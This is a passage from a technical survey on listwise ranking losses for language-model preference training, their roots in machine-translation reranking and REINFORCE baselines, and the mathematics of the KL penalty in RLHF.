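The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the responses and has no setting for how much each position matters. Search engineers wanted one because people mostly look at the first few results, so putting a good page second instead of first is a worse mistake than putting a mediocre page ninth instead of eighth.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen's 2002 measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), takes this into account. Each item has a gain, usually 2^label − 1, which is divided by log2(1 + position). The sum of these values is the discounted cumulative gain:

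DCG = sum of (2^label − 1) / log2(1 + position)

NDCG is DCG divided by the DCG of the perfect order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. RankNet's 0.488 on web search is an NDCG score.

If three responses have labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, their gains are 1, 0.414 and 0, and the perfect order has a DCG of 1.261. Swapping the top two lowers NDCG to 0.829, but swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.957. The difference comes partly from the gains and partly from the positions.

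NDCG can't be used directly as a training loss. It depends on the order of the scores, and a small change in one score usually doesn't change the order, so the gradient is zero. When two items do swap places, NDCG jumps. In 2006 Burges and his co-authors published LambdaRank, which avoids this problem by multiplying RankNet's gradient for each pair by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two items. For a given difference in gain, swapping the items at positions 1 and 2 changes NDCG about 20 times as much as swapping those at positions 7 and 8.

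It is less obvious whether this weighting suits language models. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* argues that it does, since human preference rankings also put more weight on the better responses. It reports that NDCG correlates more strongly with how often people prefer a model's responses than the quantities other methods optimize do.

But a chatbot user usually gets one response, not a page of results to read from the top. The list exists only in training, so NDCG has to be justified by what training should achieve. If the goal is to make the model produce the best responses more often, separating the best from the second best is probably more useful than separating the seventh from the eighth. LambdaRank also penalizes a bad response at the top, because moving it down would raise NDCG a great deal. But it gives little weight to the difference between a poor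 response and a dangerous one when both are near the bottom. This could matter in safety training, because a language model sometimes produces responses to which it assigns low probability.

The gain formula also favors the best items much less in language models than in search. On a five-grade scale, a document with the top grade has a gain of 31, while one with a grade of 4 has a gain of 15, less than half as much. Liu and colleagues use labels between 0 and 1, so a response labeled 0.8 has 74 percent of the gain of a perfect one. With these labels, the emphasis on the top of the ranking comes almost entirely from the position discounts.

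### Ranking losses for language models

In 2023 Song and colleagues trained a language model with the Plackett–Luce loss and called the method Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) gives a Plackett–Luce version of its loss in an appendix, citing both Luce and Plackett, but reports no experiments with it. Liu and colleagues proved that both losses are ListMLE with DPO's score in place of a search engine's. They call this type of loss ineffective for language models, and in their tests it did no better than pairwise DPO.

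Their explanation is that such methods discard the label values. A list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 has the same effect on training as one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, because both produce the same ranking, although the order of the second list is nearly random. The losses also force an order on ties. Their own method, LiPO-λ, applies LambdaRank's weights to the DPO loss for every pair in the list, so a pair with nearly equal labels gets almost no weight.

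To test LiPO-λ, the researchers fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model and sampled eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The researchers calculated the losses with RAX, an open-source ranking library. LiPO-λ beat DPO, PRO and several other losses on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. Pairwise DPO also improved when it used more than one pair from each list, but LiPO-λ gained more and kept improving as the lists grew longer. The researchers used the same reward model to label the responses and to choose which version of each trained model to keep, so the comparison partly favors methods that fit that reward model closely.

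Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, used the same weights on mathematics problems, where the degree of error matters because two wrong solutions may differ in how many steps they get right. Ordinary DPO data often leave out one of the two. For each problem they collected ten solutions, at least one correct, and had ChatGPT score each from −100 to 100. They report that the method consistently outperformed DPO on four datasets with five language models. They cite Burges's 2006 work and the learning-to-rank literature.

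*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024), later retitled *Permutative Preference Alignment*, trains on an approximation of NDCG itself. Sorting a list is equivalent to multiplying it by a matrix of zeros and ones that assigns each item to a position. The paper replaces this matrix with one whose entries can be fractions, similar to probabilities. An item can then be mostly in first place and partly in second, so a small change in its score changes the result only slightly. A temperature controls how closely the matrix approximates a true sort.

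Each prompt in the training data had eight responses, scored by the open reward model ArmoRM. These were the two highest-scoring responses, the two lowest-scoring, and four chosen at random from the rest. The NDCG method beat the other losses on models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, including when GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers.

They also tested how much of the ranking matters by running DPO on the best response against the worst, on the best against all the others, and on every possible pair. Using all the losing responses worked better than using only the worst, but adding the pairs that didn't involve the best response gave no significant further gain. This suggests that much of the benefit of a list comes from the top choice, which is the part of the ranking Ziegler and colleagues collected in 2019. The order of the lower places may still carry information that the pairwise loss uses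 poorly.

| Type of loss | Use in ranking | Use in preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise hinge | RankSVM, 2002 | SLiC, 2023 |
| Pairwise logistic | RankNet, 2005 | Reward models; DPO, 2023 |
| Pairs weighted by position | LambdaRank, 2006 | LiPO-λ and TPO, 2024 |
| Top choice from a list | ListNet, 2007 | OpenAI's best-of-four reward model, 2019 |
| Plackett–Luce on the full ranking | ListMLE, 2008 | PRO and an appendix to the DPO paper, 2023 |
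| Smooth approximation of NDCG | NeuralNDCG | Ordinal Preference Optimization, 2024 |

### Retrievers and rerankers

Jin and colleagues borrow the structure of a search engine as well as its losses. In a typical search engine, a fast retriever picks candidates from millions of documents, then a slower reranker reads the query and each candidate together and ranks the candidates. In their comparison, the documents are all possible responses up to some maximum length, the language model is the retriever, and the reward model is the reranker. Best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, is then the same as retrieving n documents and reranking them.

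The comparison also applies to the networks' architectures. A retriever usually encodes the query and the document as separate vectors and scores the document by their dot product. A language model similarly scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector with a vector that summarizes the text so far. A reward model reads the prompt and response together, as a reranker does with a query and document. However, a retriever scores a whole document at once, while a language model builds its response one token at a time.

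As evidence for the analogy, Jin and colleagues show that a retriever is more likely to find a relevant passage when it returns more passages, and that a language model is more likely to solve a mathematics problem when it makes more attempts. This is weak support, because almost any system does better with more attempts. A more useful test is whether methods from search improve the language model.

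LARPO borrows three techniques: losses on lists, training on hard negatives (wrong answers that look plausible), and keeping responses from earlier rounds of training in the list. It generates ten responses per prompt, has a reward model rank them, trains the language model on the ranking, and repeats. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way had a win rate of 31.1 to 34.9 percent after adjustment for answer length, compared with 18.9 percent for repeated rounds of DPO.

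A separate experiment compared the losses over three rounds of training. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates.

| Loss | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| Pairwise | 41.4 | 36.4 |
| Contrastive (top choice) | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| ListMLE | 49.8 | 38.0 |
| "LambdaRank" | 43.8 | 40.3 |

Every listwise loss did better than the pairwise loss, but which one did best depended on both the model being trained and the reward model. With a stronger reward model, the contrastive loss's score on the first Mistral model rose from 31.6 to 41.5 percent, overtaking LambdaRank's, which rose only from 34.9 to 35.8 percent.

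The quotation marks are there because the formula Jin and colleagues print omits the position weights that distinguish LambdaRank from RankNet. The formula adds up the pairwise logistic loss over every pair in the list, which is RankNet's loss. If their code matches the formula, the last row of the table measures only the benefit of using more pairs.

They cite Burges's overview of the ranking algorithms, the ListMLE paper, and Bradley and Terry, but not Luce or Plackett. They describe LiPO as the closest earlier work and say it relies on existing ranked data. But for LiPO, Liu and colleagues sampled their own responses and ranked them with a reward model, though they did this once rather than after each round.

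### What the model assumes about people

In 1994 the sociologists Paul Allison and Nicholas Christakis explained how to fit logit models to ranked items with software for Cox's survival method. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, sets the Cox and Plackett–Luce formulas side by side and calls the link "relatively little known". He cites Cox, Luce and Plackett, but not Allison and Christakis or Beggs and colleagues' 1981 study.

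Cox's method assumes proportional hazards. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens to those it hasn't happened to yet, such as the death rate among surviving patients. Hazards are proportional if one patient's rate is always the same multiple of another's. Nagpal applies this assumption to the value people place on a response. If a bland answer is acceptable to nearly everyone, while a political joke delights half the readers and offends the rest, the hazards are unlikely to be proportional. The Plackett–Luce model, Bradley–Terry reward models and DPO will then probably misestimate people's preferences.

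In Nagpal's version of Cox's formula, the item with the smallest value comes first, just as the patient with the shortest survival dies first. This suits his example of how long code takes to run, since less time is better. But he also says that the response with the higher utility wins, which requires reversing the scale. With two responses, the reversal only changes the sign of the scores, but with three or more it changes the probabilities. For responses A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking A, C, B has a probability of 0.179 if people choose the best response first, but 0.216 if they eliminate the worst first.

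Nagpal's note contains no experiments. Its most practical suggestion is to combine rankings with absolute ratings. Survival researchers have a standard way of estimating the shared death rate that Cox's formula leaves out. The same method could estimate how people's ratings are distributed, which can't be learned from the rankings alone.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement more directly by fitting several Plackett–Luce models at once, one for each group of people with similar preferences. Pairwise comparisons are not enough for this. For example, in one population, half the labelers might rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half might rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. In both populations, half the labelers prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D, so pairwise comparisons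 give the same results. Rankings of any three responses also match, so only rankings of all four can distinguish the populations.

Adapting a 2016 result by Zhao and colleagues, they state that separating k groups requires rankings of at least 2k responses. In their simulations, comparisons of two responses did no better than random guessing when there were three or four groups. This is a stronger reason to collect rankings than efficiency, because collecting more comparisons can make up for inefficiency but cannot identify the groups if the comparisons are separate and anonymous.

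Long rankings are expensive to collect, so *MoPLEx* generates extra responses from the untrained model and places them at the bottom without ranking them against each other. When trained ranking models scored the responses, more than 81 percent of the extra ones fell below the existing ones. On two datasets, the method improved grouping accuracy by an average of 43.7 percent and ranking accuracy by 15.2 percent over a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

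### Listwise training in 2026

Because a ranking can also be wrong, *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) changes the Plackett–Luce loss to a weighted average of the loss for the given ranking and the loss for the worst possible one. The developer sets the weights by choosing a number between 0 and 1 for how much to distrust the given ranking.

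The researchers prove that the worst ranking always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so the computer can find it by sorting the list instead of checking, say, all 40,320 possible orders of eight responses. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 3.721. If the given ranking is A, B, C and the distrust is 0.1, the combined loss is 0.9 × 0.721 + 0.1 × 3.721, or 1.021. In their experiments, the correction largely preserved performance when the rankings were accurate, and it helped most when the errors were severe and near the top of the list.

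Errors of this kind are likely because most of the rankings in this research don't come from people. A reward model or ChatGPT produced the rankings in the main experiments on LiPO, TPO, Ordinal Preference Optimization and LARPO. The reward model was often trained on pairs, so training on its rankings passes on more of what it learned from those pairs but adds no new human judgments. Liu and colleagues included one test on OpenAssistant data, which people had ranked.

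Haldar and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that training on rankings was still "underexplored in practice" compared with training on pairs. They proposed a family of losses that treat high-ranked and low-ranked responses as samples from two distributions and train the model to separate them. On models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, two of these losses consistently did better than the Plackett–Luce version of DPO and a method based on the Mallows model, an older alternative to Plackett–Luce that makes a ranking less likely the further it is from a central one.

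In that experiment, five language models wrote the responses and a reward model ranked them. The researchers kept only the rankings in which neighboring responses had clearly different scores. This filter removed the near-ties that Wu and colleagues' correction is partly meant to handle, so the results apply to cleaner rankings than a developer would usually get from people.

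## Reranking and reinforcement learning in machine translation before RLHF

Before RankNet existed, translation researchers trained models to choose among a system's outputs. A translation system of the early 2000s searched through many combinations of words and phrases and could output an n-best list, the n candidate translations with the highest scores. The top candidate was often not the best, so researchers trained a second model to reorder the list. Michael Collins had introduced a similar method in 2000 for parsing, which is working out a sentence's grammatical structure.

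### From n-best lists to best-of-n

Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, started from the 1,000 best English candidate translations for each of 993 Chinese sentences. They scored each candidate with a weighted sum of features, such as its probability under a word-by-word translation model and whether its quotation marks came in pairs. Their algorithm learned the weights by comparing pairs of candidates for the same sentence. Whenever the better candidate failed to outscore the worse one by a required margin, the algorithm moved the weights toward the better candidate's features and away from the worse one's.

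One version of the algorithm skipped pairs of closely ranked candidates, using a pair only if one candidate's rank number was at most half the other's and at least 20 ranks separated them. The required margin was proportional to 1/p − 1/q for candidates at ranks p and q, which is 0.98 for ranks 1 and 50 but 0.005 for ranks 100 and 200. This emphasis on the top ranks suits translation because a system outputs only its top candidate, so the order of the bad ones hardly matters. Two years later, LambdaRank's weights also emphasized the top ranks.

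The researchers measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human reference translations. The best reranker raised the score on 878 test sentences from 31.6 to 32.9. Minimum error rate training, the established way of setting the weights, also reached 32.9. The 95 percent confidence interval was ±0.9 points, so the experiment supports reranking but doesn't favor either method of training the reranker. The features came from a 2003 workshop at Johns Hopkins University. *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), by Och, Gildea and colleagues, describes the workshop's system, which also picked the highest-scoring candidate from an n-best list.

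Best-of-n follows the same steps with a language model and a reward model. In 2021, for example, OpenAI researchers sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school math problem and kept the one that a trained verifier scored highest.

| Step | N-best reranking, 2004 | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Getting candidates | The 1,000 highest-scoring translations from the system's search | n random samples from the language model |
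| Judging them for training | An automatic metric compares them with reference translations | People compare the responses |
| Scoring | Weighted sum of hand-designed features | Neural network that reads the text |
| Choosing | Highest score | Highest score |
| Effect on the generator | None | None |

The scorers also differ in whether they take the generator's own probability into account. Collins and Koo (2005), in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, kept it as one term of the score:

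score = α₀ × (log-probability under the base parser) + weighted sum of the other features

When α₀, the weight on log-probability, is 1, a parse whose log-probability is 2 lower than another's ranks higher only if its other features contribute over 2 more to its score. Best-of-n has no log-probability term, but it rarely needs one when n is small, because responses that are very unlikely under the language model are seldom sampled.

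For every sentence, Collins and Koo wanted the best parse on the list to outscore all the others. One of the two losses they set out was

loss = log(1 + sum of e^−(best parse's score − other parse's score))

where the sum runs over the other parses. This is a rearrangement of the loss that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 for choices among four texts. Collins and Koo trace the underlying probability to work on parsing by Ratnaparkhi, Roukos and Ward in 1994 and by Johnson and colleagues in 1999.

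Collins and Koo's main experiments used the plain sum of the exponentials as the loss instead of the logarithmic loss, because it was much faster to compute with their feature selection method. On a subset of the data, 3,500 rounds of training with the logarithmic loss took 20 hours, while 10,000 rounds with the exponential loss took 40 minutes. The reranker added about 500,000 features to the base parser and raised its accuracy from 88.2 to 89.75 percent on a measure that combines precision and recall. Collins and Koo also found that it helped to weight each wrong parse by how much worse it was than the best parse. LiPO uses similar weights for language models.

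A scorer can fail when it is used on candidates that differ from those it was trained on. A parser does unusually well on sentences from its own training data, so lists of candidate parses for those sentences would have misled the reranker. Collins and Koo therefore divided their 36,000 training sentences into chunks of 2,000 and parsed each chunk with a model trained on the other 34,000. In RLHF, the mismatch grows as training changes the language model. Ziegler and colleagues addressed this by collecting new comparisons throughout training. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting model 71 percent of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs.

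### Tuning as Ranking

Unlike reranking, tuning changes the translation system itself, by setting the weights that guide its search. In 2010 most researchers still tuned with minimum error rate training, which looks for the weights that give the system's top-ranked translations the best BLEU score. This method couldn't handle more than a couple of dozen features, which discouraged researchers from inventing new ones.

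*Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) turned tuning into a yes-or-no classification problem. In its example, "he goes not" and "she not go" are candidate translations of the French sentence "il ne va pas", with quality scores of 0.28 and 0.12 and feature values of [2, 4] and [6, 1]. Subtracting the worse candidate's features from the better one's gives a positive training example, [−4, 3], and the reverse gives a negative one, [4, −3]. A standard classifier is then trained to find weights that give the positive examples weighted sums above zero. Weights of −2 and 1 give [−4, 3] a weighted sum of 8 + 3 = 11, which is the difference between the candidates' scores under those weights.

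Using every pair would have produced billions of examples, so for each sentence Hopkins and May drew 5,000 pairs at random, discarded those whose quality scores differed by less than 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest differences. They scored quality with BLEU+1, a version of BLEU that works on single sentences. They wanted the system to prefer good translations to bad ones, not to learn small differences. Sun and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for reward models, comparing responses of similar quality. The two recommendations suit different kinds of labels. When people disagree about a close pair, the split in their votes shows how far apart the responses are, but BLEU+1 always ranks a given pair the same way, so a close pair mostly adds the metric's own errors.

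Hopkins and May's main classifier was a logistic regression program. Logistic regression on feature differences is Springall's 1973 model, and also RankNet without the hidden layer. Hopkins and May cite RankNet, ListNet and a 1999 ranking paper by Herbrich and colleagues, but not Springall or Bradley and Terry. By the standard used for RLHF papers, RankNet is a named ancestor of their method and Bradley–Terry is an indirect one.

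The translation system used the classifier's weights to produce new candidates for the next round, for up to 30 rounds. To keep the system stable, each round's weights were 10 percent new and 90 percent old. BLEU+1 filled the role that human labelers have in RLHF, and the comparisons trained the generator's own scoring function without a separate reward model.

Hopkins and May tested the method on Urdu, Arabic and Chinese with two kinds of translation system and two sets of features. In all 12 combinations it did about as well as the alternatives or better. On Urdu with a phrase-based system it scored 18.2 BLEU, against 17.7 for minimum error rate training. With thousands of features, minimum error rate training fell to nearly 0 BLEU, while the new method matched MIRA, a more complicated algorithm that few groups had adopted. The new method was also more consistent, with a standard deviation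 of 0.05 over five repetitions of one experiment, compared with 0.13 for minimum error rate training. One of the paper's anonymous reviewers implemented the method during the review period and replicated the results.

Hopkins and May called the method pairwise ranking optimization, or PRO, an abbreviation it shares with Song and colleagues' Preference Ranking Optimization of 2023.

### Margin losses on sequence probabilities

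Neural networks replaced these feature-based systems from about 2016. A neural translation or summarization model assigns a probability to any output text, so its log-probability can take the place of the weighted sum of features. A ranking loss on these log-probabilities then trains the generator directly.

The ranking support vector machine, which grew out of Herbrich's work and which Thorsten Joachims applied to search clicks in 2002, supplies the form of loss. For a better and a worse item, its loss is

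max(0, 1 − (better item's score − worse item's score))

SLiC-HF, a 2023 method from Google, replaces the scores with the log-probabilities of two responses and the constant 1 with an adjustable margin. If the margin is 1, the preferred response has a log-probability of −20, and the other has −19, the loss is 2. If training moves these values to −18.5 and −19.5, the loss is 0 and the pair has no further effect.

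Unlike the logistic loss, the margin loss doesn't push an undefeated item's score toward infinity. But once the gap between two responses' scores reaches the margin, the pair stops affecting training, so the size of the gap doesn't show how strongly people prefer one response.

BRIO, a summarization method that Yixin Liu and colleagues published in 2022, applies a margin loss to a list of candidate summaries ranked by ROUGE, an automatic metric that measures overlap with a reference summary. The required margin between two summaries grows with the number of places between them in the ranking. The trained model generates several candidates and chooses among them by their probability, so one network acts as both generator and reranker.

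RRHF, from 2023, ranks responses by a reward model's scores and drops the margin from the ranking loss. The loss is then zero whenever the preferred response is at least as probable as the other, so RRHF also trains the model to imitate the best response in each list. Like BRIO, it divides each log-probability by a measure of the text's length, because adding words to a text lowers its probability.

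BRIO cites Herbrich's 1999 paper on the ranking support vector machine as an early example of a margin-based loss. RRHF credits BRIO, and SLiC-HF extends SLiC, a 2022 method whose developers took one of the losses they tested from BRIO. The margin loss therefore reached language models through summarization research, and each of these papers can be traced back to Herbrich's through citations.

### Reinforcement learning on whole sentences

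Neural translation models originally learned to predict the next word of a human translation, given the correct words before it. In use, a model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and people judge the whole sentence. BLEU measures the whole sentence but provides no gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the output words unchanged.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this. The system samples an output, computes its reward, and changes the weights in proportion to

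(reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the output

The update makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled output. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the gradients of the log-probability average to zero over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying every gradient by the baseline leaves that average at zero, so subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update.

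The baseline reduces noise. If every translation of a sentence scores between 60 and 70, training without a baseline strongly raises the probability of even the worst one when it is sampled, and the model comes to favor the good ones only after many samples. With a baseline of 65, training lowers the probability of the worst one right away.

In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook applied REINFORCE to translation, summarization and image captioning, with automatic metrics as rewards. There are too many possible sentences for an untrained model to find good ones by random sampling, so they first trained the model on next-word prediction. They then used REINFORCE on the last few words of each sentence and gradually extended it toward the beginning. Their baseline was a small regression model that predicted the reward from the network's internal state.

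In 2017, Steven Rennie and colleagues at IBM replaced the learned baseline with a simpler one, the reward of the caption the model produces by taking the most likely word at every step, as it would in use. Their method, self-critical training, subtracts this reward from a sampled caption's reward, so a sampled caption is reinforced only if it scores higher than the model's normal output. The best CIDEr score on a standard captioning benchmark rose from 104.9 to 114.7.

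### Human ratings as the reward

By 2018 translation researchers were also learning rewards from people. An e-commerce company had collected 148,000 user ratings, on a five-star scale, of about 70,000 translated product titles. Training on the ratings had failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to collect better human feedback. They had two systems translate sentences from German TED talks into English and chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose the better translation in each pair or reported no preference. Some items appeared twice to check each rater's consistency.

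They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| The same, after adjusting for each rater's habits | 0.282 | No adjustment possible |
| Agreement with oneself | 0.401 | 0.509 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent raters | 0.506 (8 raters) | 0.391 (5 raters) |

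The adjustment put each rater's scores on a common scale to correct for people who give mostly fours or mostly twos. Raters were more consistent with themselves when they compared translations than when they scored them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They found comparing slightly easier on average, although they had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

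Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two neural networks to predict the human judgments, one by regression on the ratings and the other by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs. The network trained on adjusted ratings did better when they checked the predictions against the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human reference. This may be partly because it had more data, since 800 translations give 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. Using this network as the reward in reinforcement learning improved the translation system by more than 1 BLEU point.

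This contradicts Ziegler and colleagues, who said a year later that they used comparisons because people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The adjustment for each rater's habits may explain some of the difference. In NVIDIA's 2024 experiments, ratings and preferences worked about equally well, which suggests that neither is better in general.

The 2018 system by Kreutzer and colleagues had all the main parts of RLHF: human judgments, a learned reward and reinforcement learning on a text generator. Their paper cites both Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Their reward network was small and trained from scratch, whereas Ziegler and colleagues started theirs from a pretrained language model. The 2018 system also learned from a fixed log of judgments, because a translation service can ask a user to rate the translation on the screen but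 can't expect the same user to rate many alternatives.

Ziegler and colleagues cite Ranzato's 2015 paper when surveying earlier reinforcement learning on text. They also cite "Kreutzer et al. (2018)" for learning translation rewards from human evaluations, which could refer to either the rater study or the paper on product titles. In the other direction, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper alongside the translation work. The connection was weaker in later accounts of the field. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace RLHF to two 2011 papers on learning from preferences and don't mention translation in that history.

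### Baselines from the other samples

If a system samples several outputs for the same input, the other samples can provide the baseline. The leave-one-out baseline for each output is the average reward of the rest:

baseline for output i = (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, computed a baseline from several samples per problem and tested it on the traveling salesman problem, where a network has to output the shortest route through 20 cities. They treated this as a translation task, from a list of cities to an ordering of them. Taking several samples per problem requires little extra compute because the part of the network that reads the input runs only once. Their method reached the same performance with less data than methods that took one sample at a time, including one with a self-critical-style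 baseline.

The leave-one-out baseline worked better still when the samples for a problem were all different. Kool, van Hoof and Welling derived an unbiased estimate from such samples in a follow-up paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020). Their slides for the paper credit the baseline to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

RLHF at first used proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. It trains a second network, often as large as the language model, to predict the reward and act as a baseline. It also clips updates that would change the model's probabilities too much at once. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere argued that RLHF needs neither, because it starts from a language model that already writes well. They found that clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time. In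 their tests, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, which they credited to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues, outperformed proximal policy optimization without a second network.

In the same month, DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of proximal policy optimization without the value network. GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including that response, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table shows both calculations for four responses to one prompt.

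| Score | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out result | Score minus group average | GRPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.0 | 1.633 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.167 | −0.667 | −0.5 | −0.816 |
| 0.5 | 1.167 | −0.667 | −0.5 | −0.816 |

The leave-one-out result is always k/(k − 1) times the difference from the group average, and here that factor is 4/3. Before the division by the standard deviation, the two baselines therefore differ only in the size of the training step. Adding 100 to all four scores would change neither result, so both baselines remove the prompt-level constant that a reward model can't learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

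Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its results would stay the same if the four scores were a tenth as large, while the leave-one-out results would shrink to a tenth. On mathematics problems, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a single correct answer among 64 gets 7.9 under GRPO and 1 under leave-one-out. If 32 of the 64 answers are correct, each correct answer gets 1 under GRPO and 0.51 under leave-one-out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticized GRPO for giving extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model, and proposed removing the division.

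Much of the openly documented training of 2025 used some version of this group baseline. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. Alibaba's Qwen team changed how GRPO limits the size of updates but kept the group average and the standard deviation. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with a variant that omits the standard deviation. Lambert's 2026 textbook covers REINFORCE, its leave-one-out version, proximal policy optimization and GRPO. Companies with closed models rarely disclose which algorithm they use.

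## The KL penalty and its origin in control theory

RLHF developers have usually used the KL penalty to limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point. Physicists and control theorists had worked out its mathematics, including a formula for the best possible model under the penalty, more than a decade before OpenAI applied the penalty to GPT-2 in 2019.

### The objective and its best solution

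KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives response y to a prompt, and ρ(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it. Then

KL(π‖ρ) = sum over y of π(y) × log(π(y) / ρ(y))

The result is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A trained model that always gives C has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.609 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(ρ‖π), is infinite because the trained model never gives A or B. RLHF puts the trained model first, so the penalty is large for giving responses that are very unlikely under the reference model but small for dropping common ones. A model that never gives A, and gives B and C with probabilities 0.6 and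 0.4, has a divergence of only 0.693 nats, even though A makes up half of the reference model's responses.

The RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = sum over y of π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π‖ρ)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score and β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. To find the best π, treat each probability as a variable and add a multiplier μ for the requirement that they sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

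r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) − β − μ = 0

Moving the logarithm to one side gives

log(π(y)/ρ(y)) = r(y)/β − (1 + μ/β)

The last bracket is the same for every response, so after exponentiating both sides it becomes a constant factor. The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes that factor:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = sum over y of ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The best model under the penalty is therefore the reference model with each probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. The table shows this calculation for rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

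| | Reference | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.412 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.317 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.271 |
| Average reward | 0.700 | | | 1.350 | 0.860 |
| KL from reference | 0 | | | 0.323 | 0.020 |

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, and as β approaches 0 all the probability moves to C. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the optimum, so the prompt-level constant has no effect here either.

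A little more algebra shows why this solution is the only one. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z, a step that DPO later turned into a training method. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

KL divergence is never negative, so no model can score above β log Z, and only π* reaches it. In the example with β = 1, this maximum is 1.027. A model that always gives C scores 2 − 1.609 = 0.391, which is lower than the unchanged reference model's 0.700.

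### The same formula in physics and control

In statistical physics, this result is called the Gibbs variational principle. A system at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution over its states that minimizes average energy minus temperature times entropy, where entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Each state then has probability proportional to e^(−energy/temperature). Replacing energy with negative reward and temperature with β gives the RLHF optimum when the reference model gives all responses equal probability.

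*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) applied a method from physics to control theory. Kappen considered systems disturbed by random noise, with a controller that is penalized for steering them. One of his examples is a drunk spider walking home from a bar. The shortest route is a narrow bridge over a lake, but the spider sways at random and might fall in, so its best plan is to walk around. Finding the best plan normally means solving a difficult nonlinear equation backward from the goal.

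Kappen assumed that the cost of steering grows with the square of the control and is lower in directions where the noise is stronger. With these assumptions, a logarithmic transformation makes the equation linear. A computer can simulate the system many times without steering, weight each simulated path by e^(−cost/λ), and compute the best control from the weighted average. The unsteered system corresponds to the reference model, and λ corresponds to β. Kappen credited the transformation to earlier control research and traced it back to Schrödinger.

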